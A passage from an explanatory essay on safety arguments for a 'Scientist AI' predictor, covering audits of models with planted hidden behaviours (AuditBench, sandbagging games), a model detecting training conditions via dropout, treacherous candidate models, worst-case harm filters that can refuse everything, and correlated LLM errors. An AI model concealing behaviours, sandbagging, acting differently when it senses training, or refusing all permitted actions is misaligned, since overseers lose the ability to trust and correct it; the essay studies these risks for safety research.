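This is close to the calibrated sampling that Bengio and colleagues want, but it has two weaknesses. If a network either has a fault or doesn't, there are no intermediate stages to select for. The altered copies may also stay so close to their ancestors that they never reach a dangerous region elsewhere. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Bengio and colleagues suggest and which adds noise to each training step, has a similar problem. In theory it eventually samples low-loss networks in the right proportions, but Scherlis and Belrose point out that this would take unrealistically long for deep networks.

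### Predictors with planted faults

An audit can put an upper limit on the rate of dangerous predictors only if we know what fraction of them it would catch. To measure that fraction, researchers train networks to have a hidden objective or habit, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. Another AI system then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what its behaviour was. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts when the system could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the most useful extra tool.

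If audits of the Scientist AI caught 58% of dangerous predictors, 300 clean results would bound the rate at about 1.7% instead of 1%. But 58% is an average, and success depended heavily on how the behaviour got into the network. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in about 85% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Given that average, this implies only about 31% on models that had learned it from example conversations. Nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour, if any, resembles one that arises by accident.

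Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would flag a harmless model. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 is dangerous, and an audit catches 58% of the dangerous ones but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Only about 1% of the flagged predictors would be dangerous. A test for the Scientist AI should mix faulty predictors with clean ones, and the faults should resemble the ones its designers worry about, such as underrating one kind of harm.

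Small exercises are better at revealing weaknesses in audits than at measuring how reliable audits are. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that deliberately underperform, using ten planted models and one team of auditors. It concludes that such games currently provide qualitative insights rather than quantitative guarantees or a reliable safety case.

A planted fault also shows only that a dangerous predictor can exist. Training that rewards a fault may reach networks that ordinary training would almost never find, as with the poisoned image networks. Researchers can learn more by continuing to train the planted predictor in the ordinary way. If the fault disappears quickly, the objective can evidently correct it. If the fault survives while the loss falls to the level of an honest predictor, the objective gives little protection against it, and the safety case depends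 on training never having reached such a predictor. Researchers could also vary the strength of the planting, since a fault that appears after ten misleading examples is more worrying than one that needs 100,000.

### What LawZero has tested

LawZero doesn't appear to have published any experiments on its own predictor. It presented the July 2026 paper as a mathematical framework. Bengio and colleagues list three items of future work: limits on $R_{\text{shell}}$ for specific threats, ways to refute them, and empirical tests of their assumptions about meaning.

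In one experiment published by LawZero, existing language models detected when researchers had applied dropout (switching off random parts of a network) or random noise to their internal activations. Developers have often used dropout during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to tell that it is in training. If a predictor could do that, its answers under training conditions might not be a good guide to its answers after release. Auditors should therefore test the predictor in exactly the form in which it will run.

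The table lists the kinds of evidence that a developer could collect.

| Evidence | Premise it bears on | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks sorted by loss | Dangerous predictors are rare at initialization | A dangerous share well above the claimed $R_{\text{shell}}$ in any band |
| Many independent training runs | $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$ is small | Even a few dangerous predictors among several hundred |
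| Features of networks within one loss band | Training doesn't favour dangerous predictors by accident | A feature that training favours and that dangerous predictors have unusually often |
| Artificial harms that need one, two, three or more errors | Harmful errors have separate causes | A share that stops falling as the number of errors rises |
| Registered forecasts for larger models | Results on small networks carry over | A fault more common than the forecast allows, or one that appears suddenly |
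| Volume estimates at equal loss | Dangerous predictors occupy little of the band | A dangerous predictor with a volume as large as an honest one's |
| Estimates of rare answers | A given predictor almost never gives false reassurance on dangerous releases | A probability high enough to matter over the whole deployment |
| Blind audits of planted faults | Audits would notice a dangerous predictor | Auditors who miss many faults, or who flag clean predictors about as often |
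| Ordinary training after planting a fault | The objective corrects dangerous errors | A fault that survives at the same loss as an honest predictor |

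## Arguments that need only one safe predictor among the likely ones

Another kind of safety argument requires only that at least one of several plausible predictors is sound, even if most of them are dangerous. Developers keep all of these predictors and let the system act only where they all agree.

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a 2021 forum post, calls this approach the consensus algorithm. It starts with a finite list of candidates, such as the 100 most probable hypotheses or 100 networks from separate training runs. The system answers only if the candidates agree. Otherwise, it asks for feedback and removes the candidates that were wrong. If one candidate is harmless and always right, a harmful one can only agree with it or prevent an answer.

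### Asking for help when the models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves guarantees for a version of this idea. The system imitates a person, called the demonstrator, and can ask them to choose the next action. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts.

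At each step, the imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The imitator then assigns each possible action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

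For example, suppose one kept model of a driver gives braking a probability of 0.7 and swerving 0.3, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator brakes with probability 0.4, swerves with probability 0.3 and asks for help with probability 0.3. If the true model is among those kept and gives an action a probability of one in a million, the imitator takes that action without asking for help with at most that probability, however high a probability the other models give it.

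The true model therefore has to stay on the list. If its prior weight is $w$, the probability that it always stays there is at least $1 - \alpha/w$. With $w = 10^{-6}$ and $\alpha = 10^{-9}$, this bound is 99.9%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that requests for help become rarer over time, and that if an event is unlikely enough when the demonstrator acts, it stays unlikely when the imitator acts.

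But "unlikely enough" is an extreme condition. With two possible actions and the values above, the theorem gives a bound below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about $10^{-158{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, even over a single step. The limit on requests for help is similarly loose.

The method did much better than its bounds in a toy example, where the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. The imitator considered about half a million models and used $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client left, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the steps that called for a recommendation.

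### Taking the worst plausible estimate of harm

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio applied similar reasoning to harm. He proposed that a system reject any action that at least one plausible hypothesis predicts will cause major harm. If the plausible hypotheses include the correct one, the system will reject every action that the correct hypothesis predicts will cause major harm.

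Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turned the proposal into theorems. They used the rule with $\alpha$ to decide which theories are plausible. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $w$ its prior weight and $\delta$ an acceptable chance of failure. If $\alpha < \delta w$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau\ \text{kept}} P(H \mid x, \tau)$$

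at every time and for every context $x$. The true probability of harm is then never higher than the worst estimate among the kept theories.

Suppose that theories A, B and C put the probability of harm from an action at 0.001, 0.002 and 0.3, that their current weights are 90%, 9% and 1%, and that the limit is 0.01. The weighted average is about 0.004, so a filter that averages would allow the action. With the worst-case rule, the decision depends on $\alpha$:

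| $\alpha$ | Theories kept | Worst estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | A, B and C | 0.3 | refuse |
| 0.05 | A and B | 0.002 | allow |
| 0.5 | A | 0.001 | allow |

If C is true, allowing the action means a 30% chance of harm, but if A or B is true, refusing it loses something useful for no reason. The theorem is a reason to use the low threshold. For 95% confidence, an $\alpha$ of 0.005 is low enough only if the true theory started with more than 10% of the weight, and an $\alpha$ of 0.05 never is.

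A simpler rule for independent data needs no $\alpha$. It picks the theory with the largest product of weight and estimated harm, and uses that theory's estimate. Here the products are 0.0009, 0.00018 and 0.003, so the rule picks C and refuses. The theorem guarantees that this estimate is high enough once there is enough data, but doesn't specify how much data is enough.

Taking the worst estimate also lets a safety case assume less about simplicity. In the earlier example, the human simulator was about a million times more probable than the honest reporter, so an average would give the honest reporter's warnings almost no weight. A system using the worst-case rule with $\alpha = 10^{-7}$ would act on them. But it would also act on warnings from any other theory that fits the data and is up to about 23 bits longer than the leading one.

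### Between safety and constant refusal

Some of those other theories will predict disaster from harmless actions. One might copy the true theory but add that the next release will be a catastrophe. If the addition takes 30 bits, this theory has about a billionth of the true theory's weight. It fits every past record as well as the true theory does, so more data won't lower that ratio. If $\alpha$ is small enough to keep this theory, the filter rejects everything.

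The threshold $\alpha$ therefore has to be high enough to exclude such theories and low enough to keep the true one. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe, its prior weight is about $10^{-301}$, and an $\alpha$ below that would also keep the theory of imminent catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues informally suggest that one could collect data first and then treat the posterior as the new prior. If the true theory has reached a weight of 1% by then, an $\alpha$ of 0.0004 satisfies the condition for 95% confidence and excludes the catastrophe theory. The method could work in that case, but someone has to know roughly how much weight the true theory has.

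In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden string of ten bits set the average rewards, so there were 1,024 possible theories. If a reward exceeded a set level, the machine exploded and the episode ended. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the filter blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it blocked few actions and the machine often exploded. In between, it performed much like a filter that averaged the theories. The guarantee at 95% confidence would require an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The experiment also included the true theory among the 1,024 from the start.

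A filter's refusals are also less informative than requests for help in imitation learning, where the demonstrator's choice is evidence about which models are wrong. When a filter refuses a release, nobody learns whether the release would have caused harm, so a theory that overestimates harm keeps its weight. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions, but this would help more with familiar actions than with new ones.

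Refusing is not always safe either. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 forum post in which Cohen presented the imitation result, asked what would happen if all the well-behaved systems stopped to wait for help at once. Waiting usually does little harm when a chatbot withholds a reply, but may not be an option for a system that runs a power grid.

### When no candidate is right

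The theorems assume that the true model or theory is on the list. Cohen and colleagues consider this one of the main weaknesses of their results, because any computer model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. Cohen points out in a post that an imitator can at least be bigger than the demonstrator it models. A theory of the whole world is much harder to include, and the 2024 paper leaves open how to get bounds from partial theories.

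An approximately correct candidate may not stay on the list. Suppose a sound model assigns probability 0.5 to events to which an unsound rival assigns 0.99. After 31 such events, the sound model's weight has fallen by a factor of more than a billion relative to its rival's. With $\alpha = 10^{-9}$, the sound model could drop off the list, and the remaining candidates might all be unsound.

Bengio regards missing hypotheses as the serious danger, since wrongly included ones only make the system more cautious (though the catastrophe theory shows that this caution can be total). He proposes that the system consider every theory in the scientific literature that is consistent with the data, so that it would miss only theories that people have missed too. This addresses known dangers well. For unknown ones, he suggests a separate search for new hypotheses, because a network rarely samples hypotheses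 to which it wrongly assigns low probability.

### Unsound candidates that agree until one moment

Suppose every unsound candidate predicts accurately for years, and then all of them predict the same catastrophic action. If a sound candidate is still on the list, its prediction will differ from theirs, so the imitator will very likely query the demonstrator instead of taking the action. The demonstrator's answer then lowers the weight of all the unsound candidates at once.

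Unsound candidates can make the system ask more often by disagreeing one at a time. A commenter on Cohen's post imagined $N$ candidates, only one of them correct, and $N$ decisions. On one unknown decision, all the unsound candidates recommend a catastrophe. On each of the others, a single unsound candidate objects to the right action. The system can't tell which objection matters, so it has to ask every time. The number of requests grows in proportion to $1/w$, and the commenter guessed that $w$ for a realistic model of a person is below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

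Cohen replied that this situation is very unlikely in practice, because ordinary data would quickly eliminate most wrong models, often a large share at a time. By the time only capable models were left, the correct one would have far more weight. The important comparison is then between its weight and that of the treacherous models.

Another commenter sketched a rule that makes this comparison explicit, for models that always predict one of two answers. Suppose that the unsound models have a total prior weight of at most $m$ and the correct one has at least $w$. The system answers if the weight behind one answer exceeds the weight behind the other by more than $m$, because the unsound models can't then have decided the result. It also answers if no remaining model supports the alternative. Otherwise it asks. While the total weight is well above $m$, each request removes about half of it,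 and after that each request removes at least one model. The number of requests is therefore roughly

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{m} + \frac{m}{w}.$$

With $m = 10^{-6}$ and $w = 10^{-9}$, this is about 1,020, which would be manageable for a developer. But one participant in the discussion thought there was a significant probability that $m/w$ is at least $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$). The ratio depends partly on how much weight a simplicity prior gives to theories that contain strategic agents, and nobody knows how to measure it.

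### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers can't rank all the theories by weight for a realistic problem, so they would probably train several networks and compare their answers. This helps much less if the networks make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more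 capable models make more similar mistakes.

For a safety filter, the important question is how often every model misses the same danger. Kim and colleagues' main measure doesn't show this, because it only covers questions that both models got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, comes closer. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

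However, on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A system that answered only when all 15 agreed would therefore have been wrong on at most 1.6% of them, against 9.5% for the best model. This gives some support to requiring agreement instead of taking a vote. It also shows that no single model has to be right everywhere, since one can be right where another is wrong. But the system would refuse to answer whenever the models disagreed, which could be very often.

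The remaining 1.6% is still far more than independent errors would produce. If each of the 15 models were wrong on half the questions, independently of the others, all 15 would be wrong on only about 0.003% of them.

These studies compared released models from different developers, and the models were probably trained on much of the same text. Separate runs of one training recipe have even more in common, but McCoy and colleagues found with 100 copies of BERT that such runs can still differ widely on unusual inputs.

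### How the premise compares with a small $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$

Let $p$ be the probability that one training run produces a dangerous predictor. The product $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$ is an upper bound on $p$, and a developer who deploys a single predictor may need this bound to be below one in a million. If the developer trains $N$ predictors from separate random seeds, the chance that all of them are dangerous is $p^N$. With 20 predictors and $p = 1/2$, that chance is about one in a million. The safety case could then tolerate an enrichment factor hundreds of thousands of times larger than with a single predictor.

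This much weaker premise is also easier to test. If $p$ were one half, five runs would all be safe only about 3% of the time, so five safe runs are fairly strong evidence that $p$ is lower.

The formula $p^N$ is exact for a fixed recipe, because separate seeds give independent draws. If a flaw in the dataset leads every run to underrate the same danger, this shared mistake makes $p$ equal to 1, and extra runs don't help. A reviewer who thinks such a flaw has a 1% chance of existing can't put the overall risk below 1%, however many predictors the developer trains. Clean runs are evidence against such a flaw only if the auditors can recognise it. Using different datasets and network designs should help, but the correlations between companies' models suggest that it won't remove the problem.

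The Bayesian version avoids repeated training runs, but its theorems assume exact weights on theories and an exact search for the most alarming plausible theory. In practice, a trained network would have to approximate both. Bengio and colleagues list correcting for the network's errors and preventing an agent from exploiting them as open problems. For each dangerous action, the network has to find at least one plausible theory that predicts the harm, though it doesn't have to weigh every theory correctly. Whether training produces a network that does this reliably again depends on inductive bias.
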